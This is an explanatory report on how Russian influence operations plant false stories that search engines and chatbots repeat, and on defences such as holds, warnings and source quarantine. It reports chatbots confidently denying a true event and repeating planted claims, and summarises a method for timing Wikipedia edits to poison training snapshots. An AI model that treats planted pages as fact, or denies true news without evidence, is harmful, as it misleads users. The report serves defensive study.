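A typical campaign begins with a video from a throwaway account. A foreign news outlet then repeats the story in an article, which the fake newspapers and friendly influencers cite. In July 2024, for example, a YouTube account posted a false story about Annalena Baerbock, then Germany's foreign minister. A Nigerian news site ran it the next day, and the wider push began a day later. VIGINUM confirmed that foreign outlets ran such articles in at least half of the campaigns, and it believes that the operators paid for them. One South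 African outlet admitted taking about €620. The article puts the story on a real outlet's site, and a system that counts sources may treat the video, the article and the copies as independent confirmation.

Once the network starts promoting a story, it can spread quickly. The network has published a story on more than a hundred sites at once, and a fabricated accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for US vice-president in 2024, passed five million views on X in less than 24 hours. These numbers don't measure how many people believed a story or searched for it, and some of the reach comes from paid accounts. The EEAS calls Storm-1516 the only such operation that drew real engagement in 2025, but elsewhere in the same report it says that the operation's AI-generated videos are easy to recognise and have little impact.

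Most of these stories are not based on real events. The gap in coverage opens when a story appears and people start looking up an unfamiliar name, and it closes when somebody publishes a denial. The operators sometimes prepare for those searches. One story claimed that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought a hotel and casino in Cyprus, and Dougan's network registered a website for the hotel to support the claim, so someone who tried to check the story could have found a second planted page. Sadeghi reports that ten chatbots tested by NewsGuard in July 2024 repeated Storm-1516's stories 32% of the time and treated fake papers such as the "Boston Times" as real local news.

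Another operation, known as Overload or Matryoshka, also targets fact-checkers. Alyukov and colleagues note that it flooded analysts with requests to debunk its own material. This can slow accurate reporting, much like the fake accounts that questioned journalists after the Sutherland Springs shooting.

Overload isn't always quick, however. The EEAS found that the operation acted anywhere from days before smaller or unexpected events to 24–48 hours after them. If searches fade as quickly as in the invented example, an operation that starts a day or two after an attack would miss most of the people looking it up, though it could still exploit a question that stays unanswered for days.

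#### Who runs it

There is strong evidence that people in Russia run Storm-1516. Shared servers and registration patterns tie the fake newspapers to Dougan, whom the EU has sanctioned. The evidence that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, directs the operation is weaker. VIGINUM describes the man publicly accused of financing and coordinating it only as "a potential officer" of a GRU unit. According to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*, Bloomberg has since reported that this unit paid for the servers and AI tools. Bloomberg's source was research by Ukrainian intelligence, which has good access to the subject but also an obvious interest in it.

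Governments also word their conclusions differently. In May 2025, the French Foreign Ministry said in *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* that Russia had created the operation as part of its information war. Ten months later, the EEAS still listed it as "non-attributed" but aligned with Russia.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network copies or translates almost everything it publishes from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to the EEAS, it published about 10,000 articles a day on 101 sites in 2025. VIGINUM traced the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, and the EU has sanctioned the company.

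Hardly anyone reads these sites directly. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that one of the English-language sites averages 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard concludes that the network is writing for search engines and chatbots rather than people. That is plausible, but the audience could also be small because the network is bad at reaching people, or because its managers are paid for how much they publish. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

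The network copies content automatically, so it can spread other operations' stories. It relayed stories from at least 15 of the 77 Storm-1516 campaigns. It can also fill gaps in coverage in languages with few newsrooms. Sadeghi points to tests in which chatbots were particularly likely to cite the network in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. Even after English-language outlets have corrected a false claim, there may be no competing coverage in a smaller language.

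Some false content reaches readers through a more trusted site. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had cited the network's pages as sources. Any system that relies on Wikipedia could then repeat the network's claims.

### Gaps that operators can foresee

Unlike attacks, elections are announced in advance. On 9 June 2024, President Macron called an early election. Ten days later, Dougan's network registered a web address that imitated the site of Macron's coalition and used it to offer voters a fake €100 bonus for their support. Before Germany's election of February 2025, the network registered more than a hundred addresses in about seven weeks. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examined 45 Storm-1516 campaigns against Armenia, which began in spring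 2025, more than a year before the country voted.

Defenders also know the election date in advance. Fact-checkers have time to answer a story that appears months before the vote, but much less time if it appears in the last two days, particularly where the law restricts what anyone may say.

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk to the journalist Monika Tódová about rigging the vote. Both Šimečka and Tódová's newspaper quickly said it was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs that someone had made it with AI. But the denials were harder to spread because Slovakia's 48-hour pre-election silence had begun, when politicians may not campaign and news outlets are supposed to keep quiet about the election.

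Robert Fico's party Smer, which opposed military aid to Ukraine, won with 22.9% of the vote to Progressive Slovakia's 18.0%. The evidence that the deepfake recording swung the election is weak, although some commentators called it the first election swung by a deepfake. The last polls had shown the two parties nearly level, but Smer had led most polls that year. Two exit polls, taken after the recording had spread, put Progressive Slovakia ahead. Since even surveys of people who had just voted were wrong by several points, we can't treat the difference between the earlier polls and the result as the effect of the recording.

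De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), writing in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, also argue against attributing the election result to the recording alone. They stress that many Slovak voters already distrusted institutions and were receptive to pro-Russian claims, and that politicians helped to spread the recording. It may still have changed some votes, but nobody seems to have measured how many people heard it before voting, or what they would otherwise have done.

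Nobody has publicly proved who made the recording, so it is also uncertain whether a state was involved. The recording spread through social media and messaging apps, so the case is evidence about the value of timing but not about search engines.

### Is the cause deliberate seeding or a lack of reliable pages?

NewsGuard's test in March 2025 found a false-answer rate of 33%, while a test by Alyukov and colleagues a month later found 5%. The two tests differed in almost every respect, so these results don't necessarily contradict each other.

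| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 45 (15 claims, each asked in 3 styles) | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as a false answer | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat urging caution | Confirming the claim |
| False answers | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Answers that linked to the Pravda network | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The two studies found links to the network at fairly similar rates, as the last row shows. They differed mainly on how often the chatbots endorsed a false claim.

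Part of that difference comes from how the questions were asked. NewsGuard asked about each claim as an innocent user, as someone who assumed it was true, and as a "malign actor" trying to generate misinformation. The 150 malign prompts, a third of the test, could in principle have produced nearly all of the 151 false answers, but NewsGuard's published examples show that they did not. For example, four of the ten chatbots repeated a false story when simply asked whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump.

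The wording of the question also mattered. When NewsGuard asked ten chatbots why Zelensky had banned Trump's social network, Truth Social, which he had not done, six repeated the claim, in many cases citing Pravda pages. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and none of the 32 answers they received linked to the Pravda network. The two tests also used different chatbots and dates, so we can't attribute the whole difference to wording. But people who have already read a planted story are more likely to ask why something happened than whether it did.

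The scoring widened the gap further. Alyukov and colleagues asked for a yes or no and then an explanation, which pushes a chatbot to give a definite answer. They accuse NewsGuard of mixing up repeated claims with claims that a chatbot had flagged as disinformation. This is only partly fair, because NewsGuard counted answers with a caveat as false but put answers that identified the claim as misinformation in a separate category, which made up 48% of the total. In another 18%, the chatbot gave no real answer, though this became rarer in NewsGuard's later tests.

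The smaller figures also need care because they come from only 13 questions. The researchers put each question to four chatbots, four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 34 (8%) linked to the Pravda network, but the rate varied widely between chatbots. Microsoft's Copilot gave 28 of the 34, which was 27% of its answers, and it linked to the network every time for three of the questions. Grok gave the other 6, and ChatGPT and Gemini gave none.

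The links and the false answers also came mostly from different chatbots. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers without linking to the network. Only four answers in the study used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The links therefore can't explain most of the false answers.

The study offers reasonable evidence that chatbots linked to the network because reliable coverage was scarce. Three questions covered broad claims that mainstream outlets had widely debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers to them linked to the network. Questions about narrow claims, such as the claim that the Pentagon supervised 13 biological laboratories in Armenia, produced 20 of the 34 links. The other 14 came from questions borrowed from NewsGuard.

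Alyukov and colleagues go further and doubt that the network is trying to exploit data voids, because it copies everything, including claims that the press has covered heavily. They argue that an operation with that aim would concentrate on obscure subjects. This argument is weaker, because copying takes little effort and an operation that publishes 10,000 articles a day will fill many voids without identifying them in advance. Copying everything may even be the better strategy during breaking news, when nobody can predict which name people will look up.

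Dougan, who runs Storm-1516's fake newspapers, said at a meeting in Moscow in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". This is direct evidence of his intent, but he does not run the Pravda network. The network's intent is still inferred from its volume and tiny audience, and the EEAS says only that it "is suspected of" trying to influence AI training data.

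Intent and scarcity can both be true, since intent would explain why someone published the false page and scarcity explains why a chatbot picked it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce. Seeding adds questionable sources, and it works best where there are few reliable ones.

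The distinction still matters for defences. Blocking the network's sites removes one source of false claims but doesn't add the missing reliable coverage. Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but kept repeating the same claims from other Russian propaganda sources. Publishing reliable pages on neglected subjects would help whether or not anyone had targeted those subjects, but nobody can do that for a story that doesn't exist yet.

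### Two later tests

In *Talking points*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages on five subjects connected with the war in Ukraine. Of the 300 answers, 18% cited a source attributed to the Russian state. The share rose from 11% for neutral questions to 18% for biased ones and 24% for demands for material supporting a pro-Russian view. Only two links in the test led to the Pravda network.

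These figures measure which sources chatbots cited, not whether their answers were false. A chatbot may cite the Russian foreign ministry to report Russia's position, which can be accurate. A lack of reliable coverage also seems a poor explanation for many of the citations. Questions about Ukraine's military recruitment drew the most, although newsrooms have covered that subject extensively. It seems more likely that chatbots give too little weight to who runs a site. Reposting makes the original publisher harder to identify. ChatGPT cited an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT through an Azerbaijani site that had reposted it.

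The test that NPR and NewsGuard published in August 2026 gave better results. They asked six popular chatbots 30 questions, one neutral and one leading for each of 15 false claims spread by Russia, China or Iran. On average, the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. All six chatbots rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery.

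NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines, counting only complete failures. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the false claim uncritically, and a chatbot failed if it never challenged the claim. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and the AI summaries that appear above search results failed most often. Among the summaries, Google's did best and Bing's did worst.

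This is good evidence against assuming that chatbots always do worse than search engines, but the comparison has some limits. One of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have made search look worse than it is for most people in the West. A search page also passed if it had one reliable link among several bad ones, even though a user might not click on it. Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. That is probably true on most days, but less so when a state is promoting the claim.

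Chatbots have probably improved since March 2025, but we can't tell by how much because the tests differed. In NewsGuard's test that month, chatbots debunked false claims 48% of the time, but a third of the prompts were malign, and the newer test left out such prompts. The older test also included four less popular chatbots.

### How old the claims were

To learn about the coverage gap from these tests, we need to know how long each claim had been circulating when researchers asked about it.

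| Test | Age of the claims |
|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | From a few weeks or less to nearly three years |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | From about nine days to several years |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | Mostly long-running debates rather than single claims |
| NPR, July 2026 | From two weeks or less to more than seven months |

None of the studies reports results for claims that were only a few hours old. The effigy story was among the newest claims NewsGuard tested. One chatbot cited a Pravda article about it dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its results, though Storm-1516 had already staged a similar video in May 2024. The newest claim in the study by Alyukov and colleagues was that a missile had killed NATO generals in the city of Sumy. It probably refers to a Russian strike nine days before their test. News outlets worldwide had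 covered that strike heavily, and none of the 32 answers linked to the Pravda network.

The method makes very new claims hard to test. Researchers usually choose claims that somebody has already shown to be false, and NewsGuard's analysts had written a fact check on every claim in the NPR test. By that point, the coverage gap has often closed. The 33%, the 5% and the good results in 2026 therefore mostly reflect how chatbots answer once reliable reports exist, or on narrow subjects that never attracted any. These results are relevant to an election story that people look up for months, but they are of little use for judging answers on the first evening after an attack. To measure those early answers, researchers would have to start asking chatbots about an event within minutes, repeat the questions every hour, and score the answers once the facts were known.

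## Waiting, warning and declining to answer

Until reliable news coverage appears, the companies that run search engines and chatbots can hold back new pages for a fixed time, show an answer with a warning that the facts are unsettled, or have the system decline to answer.

Holding back new pages keeps people from finding a planted page until later, when fewer of them are searching and a reliable report may already be online. A warning leaves the false claim on the screen and relies on the reader to discount it. A system that declines to answer shows no false claim, but it also withholds any true answer it might have found. Holds and warnings likewise delay or cast doubt on true pages, and many new pages are true even in the first hours after an event.

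### Google's notices

Since 2021, Google has used systems trained to show a warning when a topic is evolving rapidly and a range of sources has yet to cover it. The box above the results begins "It looks like these results are changing quickly" and adds that reliable sources can take time to cover a new topic. Google's announcement used the example of a search for a UFO filmed travelling at 106 mph. The announcement describes only an added notice, which doesn't identify unreliable results, so a planted page could stay at the top of the list.

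A separate notice from 2020 appears when nothing matches the search well, and another from 2022 appeared when Google's systems had little confidence in the overall quality of the results.

Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, measured how often these notices appear. They collected 1.4 million different queries that people had shared on social media as ready-made search links, and ran them all on Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. The "changing quickly" notice appeared for 2 queries in the first round, 2 in the second and 10 in the third, and never twice for the same query. One of the first two was "biden zionist", searched ten days after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. At least six of the last ten concerned a years-old rumour about a supposed 1998 magazine interview with Donald Trump, so the notice can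 apparently also appear when an old claim resurfaces.

These counts are weak evidence of how often the notice appears when people need it. The links dated from 2006 to 2023, so few of the queries could have been about that week's news.

The evidence on the low-quality notice is stronger, but it isn't encouraging. The notice appeared for 301 queries in the first round, 221 in the second and none in the third. In June 2024, the researchers ran the original 301 queries again 73 times, about four and a half hours apart. Forty always produced the notice, 166 never did and 90 sometimes did. From one run to the next, an average of 3.2% of the queries with the notice lost it, sometimes when the results were almost the same. By August the notice had vanished. The average quality of the sites in the results had hardly changed, so Google had probably dropped the notice without fixing the problem.

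Even while Google was using the notice, it was missing from nearly all the unreliable results pages. Robertson and colleagues scored each site's reliability from 0 to 1 and picked out the results pages that averaged 0.5 or less. In the first round, fewer than one in 200 of those pages carried the notice. The researchers suggest that Google set a very cautious threshold because it worried more about unnecessary warnings than about missing ones. That is understandable, but it means that people can't assume that results without a warning are reliable.

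Robertson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which warnings generally helped people judge poor or biased search results. One experiment suggested that warnings about sources of unknown reputation also slightly reduced trust in accurate sources. During a coverage gap, the first accurate report may well come from a source of unknown reputation.

### Where a delay has worked

The clearest measurement of what a delay achieves comes from Wikipedia and concerns training data rather than search. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site, but twice a month it publishes a snapshot of the whole encyclopedia, which developers use to train language models. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but any bad edit present when an article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently.

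Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that someone could time a Wikipedia edit to land just before the snapshot. Using public edit records, and without changing anything on Wikipedia, they estimated that 6.5% of English articles were vulnerable to this. The share in the other languages they checked ranged from about 1% to 25%. The estimate assumes an attacker gets only one attempt per article, which biases it downward, but it also ignores the limits and bans that Wikipedia would impose on anyone making so many edits.

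One remedy they proposed was to capture the articles in random order over a longer period, so that nobody could predict when a given article's turn would come. Editors took an average of 2.5 hours to catch vandalism, so spreading the snapshot over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles. The other remedy was to hold each finished snapshot for a while and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. The speed at which editors undid bad edits shows what a hold would gain:

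| Time since the bad edit | Share already undone |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% |
| 30 minutes | about 65% |
| 1 hour | about 68% |
| 1 day | 90% |

A five-minute wait would leave 50% of these edits in the snapshot and a one-day hold would leave 10%, so more of them are removed in the first five minutes than in the rest of the day. But the percentages cover only edits that somebody eventually undid. Errors too subtle for any editor to notice aren't in the data, and a hold would not have removed them.

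Software developers have recently adopted the same defence. They build programs from packages that others publish in public registries, and automated tools propose or install new versions as they appear. An attacker who takes over a publisher's account can release a malicious version that reaches thousands of projects before anyone has looked at it. A "dependency cooldown" makes these tools ignore each new version until it has been public for some days.

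In November 2025, the engineer William Woodruff looked at ten such attacks. In eight, the attacker had less than a week to do damage, so a seven-day cooldown would have kept most of the malicious versions from users. A 14-day cooldown would have stopped all but one attack. Woodruff called the sample very small, but GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026 that found the same pattern. In one of GitHub's examples, the malicious versions of packages with more than 2 billion downloads a week were online for about two hours.

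GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, made a three-day wait the default in its update tool, Dependabot, in July 2026. The wait had been optional for a year. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects adopted it in the first ten months, and most of those chose seven days. There is no agreement on the right length. Current tools wait between two hours and 21 days, according to *package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026).

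In *on dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) argues that the count of ten attacks describes a world in which most people update quickly, and that attackers would adapt if everyone waited. The wait also needs an exception for updates that fix security flaws because, as the programmer Simon Willison points out, every hour of delay gives attackers another hour to use the flaw. Dependabot therefore lets security fixes through at once, as GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) explains. insanitybit replies that an attacker could pass off a malicious release as an urgent fix. A hold on news pages would have the same weakness, because it would need to let emergency information through, and someone could present a planted page as emergency information.

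The software cases are good evidence that a delay works when checkers are fast and waiting does little harm. Breaking news usually meets neither condition. Scanning tools and users often catch a malicious package within hours, while the typical correction on X takes 13 to 18 hours and the typical fact-check takes four days. A programmer loses little by using last week's version of a package, but an answer next week is of little use to someone searching tonight for news of an attack.

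### What fewer refusals did to chatbots

Chatbots used to decline questions about the news much more often. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares its audits of ten chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025, and attributes the change to web search. The chatbots now answered from whatever they found online, including planted pages, instead of saying that their training data had ended or refusing a sensitive topic.

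| Response to a question about a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

The first two rows are NewsGuard's headline figures, and the third, debunks, is the remainder. Debunks rose by 14 percentage points and false answers by 17, so the chatbots roughly replaced their refusals with slightly more false answers than correct ones. That is a bad trade if a false answer does much more harm than no answer, and otherwise a fairly even one.

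NewsGuard tested ten false claims and again included malicious prompts (Euronews, 2025), so the false-answer rate does not measure ordinary use. The results also vary widely by month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports a combined total of 25% for false answers and non-answers, down from 40% in June. The total for August was 35%. Because of these swings, the near-doubling of false answers from one August to the next is less certain than the disappearance of refusals.

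Every claim in the audit was false, so a chatbot that refused every question would have repeated no false claims, and one that denied every claim would have had a perfect score. The audit therefore can't measure the harm that too much caution does when a surprising claim is true.

American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Wired asked the free versions of several chatbots about it shortly before 9 a.m. New York time, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen." Perplexity said that no credible reporting supported the claim and that the user had probably seen misinformation. Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

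News outlets had already reported the capture that morning, so reliable coverage existed by then. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) suggests that ChatGPT probably answered wrongly because it hadn't searched the web. When the magazine's researchers asked the same question two days later, ChatGPT searched and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time. This explanation is better than Wired's, which blamed the age of the training data because that version's data ended in September 2024. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so may have used less computing power on it. If so, a filter meant to catch suspicious questions may have caused Perplexity's false answer.

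Neither chatbot had really declined to answer. If ChatGPT had replied that its information ended in 2024 and that it had not searched for anything newer, the reply would have been useless but harmless. Instead, it confidently told people who had heard true news that someone had fooled them. A chatbot needs as much evidence to deny a story as to confirm it, and declining to answer protects people only when the chatbot says that it lacks the information.

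#### How often models admit that they don't know

Current models differ greatly in this respect. The AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience, which rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and has no penalty for declining to answer. The company also reports how often each model guesses on questions it can't answer correctly. The first figure below comes from its November 2026 post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, and the others from its October post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*.

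| Model | Guessed when it didn't know |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

These rates are shares of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not of all questions. If two models each failed to answer 40 questions out of 100 correctly, the one with a 59% rate would give about 24 wrong answers and decline 16 times, while the one with a 4% rate would give about 2 wrong answers and decline 38 times. Developers can evidently build a leading model that usually declines to answer rather than giving a wrong answer, though the rate doesn't measure how many correct answers a model loses by declining more often.

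The way a test counts mistakes also affects how cautious a model should be. A score of zero on AA-Omniscience means as many wrong answers as right ones, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should be at least 91% sure before it answers. That standard seems more sensible for naming a murder suspect than for naming a country's capital.

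It is unclear how well these rates predict what happens in a coverage gap. The test has a fixed set of questions, so it can't include breaking news. A chatbot that has retrieved a planted page also has a sourced answer, so it may not treat the question as one it can't answer.

### When a hold is worth its cost

The same weighing of harm and benefit gives a rule for holding pages. Let q be the chance that a new page is false, H the harm it does if it is false and people see it, and C the cost of keeping it from them for the length of the hold if it is true. A hold is worthwhile when:

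q × H > (1 − q) × C

Suppose that showing a false page does ten times as much harm (H) as delaying a true one (C). If there is a 5% chance that the page is false, the expected harm is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 from showing it and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 from waiting, so the search engine should show it. If the chance is 30%, the expected harms are 3 and 0.7, so it should hold the page. The break-even chance is C ÷ (C + H), which here is about 9%. It would be 50% if the two harms were equal, and about 2% if H were fifty times C.

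The right choice therefore depends on the question as well as the page, and no single waiting period would suit all new pages. A false name for an attacker can endanger an innocent person, while most readers lose little by learning the real name a few hours later, so a hold makes sense even when the page is probably true. After a flood, a local resident's page about which bridge is still open may be no more reliable, but people who need to leave can't wait six hours for it.

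A warning makes sense when there is less doubt, because putting a warning on a true page does less harm than holding it. Suppose that a warning prevents 30% of the harm from a false page and, on a true page, does a tenth as much harm as a hold. Suppose also that showing a false page still does ten times as much harm as holding a true one. The engine should then show the page without comment if the chance of falsehood is below about 3%, add a warning between 3% and 11%, and hold the page above that. The 30% is a guess, and a company would have to measure how much harm its own warnings prevent.

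It would also have to estimate q within minutes of a page appearing, mostly from information about the source. The estimate will be rough for an unfamiliar site, but the rule requires a precise figure only when q is close to the break-even point.

### If nobody checks in the meantime

Someone has to check a page's claim while the page is on hold, because time alone does not reveal whether the claim is false. The rule's assumption that a hold prevents all the harm is therefore too generous.

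Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that software cooldowns protect people who wait only because others install the new version at once, suffer the attack and raise the alarm. If everyone waited a week, the alarm might come a week later. Paterson would rather have the registry hold each release so that automated scanners and willing volunteers can examine it before anyone else receives it. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, has worked in a similar way for decades. New packages wait 2 to 10 days before they move from its "unstable" collection to "testing".

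A search engine can hold a page back from all its users at once, as the registry can with a package. That would be fairer than leaving some users to discover the problem by being misled. But users can't complain about a page they can't find, so the company would need to show held pages to people whose job is to check them. Scanners can examine a package for malicious code without waiting for a victim, but they can't determine from a page's text who disarmed a gunman. To find that out, a reporter may have to phone the police.

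We can include this in the rule by letting f be the share of the harm that the hold prevents. A hold is then worthwhile when q × f × H > (1 − q) × C. In the example with a 30% chance of falsehood, f must exceed about 23%. If checkers are so slow that the hold prevents only a tenth of the harm, the engine should show the page.

For the main facts of a big event, f may be high even if nobody looks at the planted page. 7News could identify the man who disarmed the Bondi gunman without knowing that a website had invented Edward Crabtree. Social media users also saw the Crabtree article without using a search engine, and some of them debunked it. The objection is much stronger for an invented detail that newsrooms have no reason to look into, because the hold may end with nothing published to contradict the page.

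A hold would still prevent some of the harm because interest fades. If the number of searches halves every six hours, a 24-hour hold keeps a planted page out of about 94% of the searches that would otherwise have found it, even if nobody checks it. But a true page held for 24 hours misses the same 94%, so a longer hold also raises C. The company needs a check to tell the two apart, so that it can release the true page as soon as someone confirms it and keep holding the false one.

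## Holding back new and unknown sources

A search engine or chatbot that holds back some pages must choose them mostly by source. Source quarantine means keeping new or unknown sources out of answers, or giving them less weight, until they meet a set condition. That condition could be a minimum age, a publishing history, a good rating, a place on an approved list, or corroboration from other sources.

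### The age of a site

The simplest rule holds back a site for a set time after its domain is registered. The site that named Edward Crabtree was hours old on the night of the Bondi Beach attack, so a one-day wait would have kept it out of search results that night. The wait would not have stopped users from giving Grok the article's text.

Network security companies already use such rules, because criminals register huge numbers of domains for fraud and malware. Palo Alto Networks advises its customers to block every new domain for 32 days, according to *Strategically Aged Domain Detection* (Liu, Li and Xu, 2021).

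How much this catches depends on how soon attackers use their domains. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) examined 1.52 million domains that at least five security scanners had flagged. All first appeared on VirusTotal, a service that combines such scanners, between January and May 2026. The table covers the domains that attackers had apparently registered themselves.

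| Length of the wait | Share of attackers' domains detected within it |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 7.4% |
| 1 week | 29.9% |
| 60 days | 50% |
| 403 days | 90% |

A 32-day block would have covered between 30% and 50% of these domains. The real share could be higher, because attackers may have used a domain for some time before VirusTotal detected it. It could also be lower, because Mashood and Nabeel treated every domain at least three years old as a hacked legitimate site, which excluded old domains that attackers had bought or kept for the purpose. *MANTIS* (2025), which describes a system for predicting malicious domains, gives a more favourable figure, with 75.8% of the domains it flagged being less than a month old.

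The rule also blocks many harmless sites. Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026) counts nearly 85 million new domains in 2025 under general endings such as .com. By mid-May 2026, 10% of them were on blocklists, and Interisle estimates that criminals bought about 20%. At that rate of registration, a 32-day wait would hold back about 7.5 million domains at any moment, roughly 6 million of them harmless.

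Other estimates vary widely because companies define a bad domain differently. *DarkDNS* (2024) cites estimates of 20.1% from the internet company Akamai and 70% from Palo Alto Networks, whose count included domains that were merely suspicious or unsuitable for work. Liu and colleagues, also at Palo Alto Networks, classed only 1.27% of new domains as malicious.

The risk also depends on the domain ending. Domain Name Wire (2026) reports that 4.9% of the .com domains registered in 2025 ended up on blocklists, compared with 35% of .top domains. A search engine could therefore hold back new sites with riskier endings for longer, though an honest publisher may have chosen one because it was cheap.

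### From fraud to false news

*PREDATOR* (Hao, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that judged .com and .net domains using only information available at registration. It caught 70% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 0.35% of the others. These rates are for fraud and malware, which are far more common among new domains than false news is.

Suppose a system with those rates examined 85 million new domains, 8.5 million of them malicious. It would catch about 6 million and wrongly flag about 270,000, so 96% of its alarms would be right. Now suppose it was looking for fake news sites, and only one new domain in 10,000 was a fake news site. It would catch about 5,950 and wrongly flag about 297,000, so only 2% of its alarms would be right. The share would fall because there would be far fewer bad sites to find, even though the system would be just as good at telling them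 from good ones.

Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, trained a classifier on about 1,660 sites, a third of them disinformation, using 33 features of their domains, security certificates and hosting. It did very well on that collection. They then ran it for five days on 1.3 million websites, checked 100 of those it had labelled as disinformation, and found that only five were.

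The classifier was useful for giving human reviewers a list of suspect sites. The reviewers could quickly discard the mistakes, and they found two disinformation sites that nobody had publicly reported. As an automatic block, it would have wrongly held back 19 sites for every disinformation site it caught. Time since domain registration ranked 21st of the 33 features by how informative they were, while the presence of words such as "herald" or "tribune" in the domain ranked first.

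### What passes an age rule

An attacker can buy an old domain or register one early and wait. The hackers who breached customers of the American software company SolarWinds had registered one of their domains in 2018 and barely used it for two years. Liu and colleagues looked for domains that had little traffic for months or years and then a sudden burst. They classed 3.8% of them as malicious, three times the rate for new domains. But a burst of traffic is a poor warning sign during breaking news, because the website of a small-town newspaper near the event would probably show the same pattern.

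A search engine can also check a site's publishing history, such as how long it has carried articles and whether it has ever corrected one. This would catch an old domain that stood empty until the day of the event. It would work less well against John Mark Dougan's fake newspapers, which publish reworded real news first. Building that history takes time and money, so these checks probably deter opportunists more than states.

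Many false claims can be published on existing sites. 4chan, where the threads about the Las Vegas shooting appeared, had been online since 2003. Guerra and colleagues put their new sites on GitHub Pages, a hosting service whose own domain is years old, so a rule that holds back new sites would have to date each site on a shared host separately. Attackers also break into legitimate sites. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025), a 39-month study of phishing, found that attackers had registered 66.1% of the domains themselves and hacked the rest. Blocklists took a median of 16.3 days to detect the attackers' own domains and 86 days to detect the hacked ones.

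Search engines already exclude many obscure new sites unintentionally, by not indexing them. This probably happened to the low-visibility pages in the experiment by Guerra and colleagues.

### Ratings, approved lists and a Chinese cargo plane

Reputation ratings measure how an outlet usually behaves. NewsGuard, for example, gives news sites a score out of 100. A low score can help a search engine hold back a site that has repeatedly published false stories, but a new site has no score. The search engine then has to choose between trusting unrated sites and excluding them all. An approved list admits only outlets that someone has already vetted, so it would have excluded the Crabtree site whatever its age.

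Holding back new and unknown sources would not have stopped a false story that spread during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. Social media users posted screenshots from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 and claimed that a Chinese cargo plane had switched off its transponder and secretly flown military aid to Iran. The screenshots showed a flight by Cargolux, an airline based in Luxembourg. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, checked the flight numbers for NewsGuard and found that none of the planes had entered Iranian airspace. Cargolux and Flightradar24 said the same.

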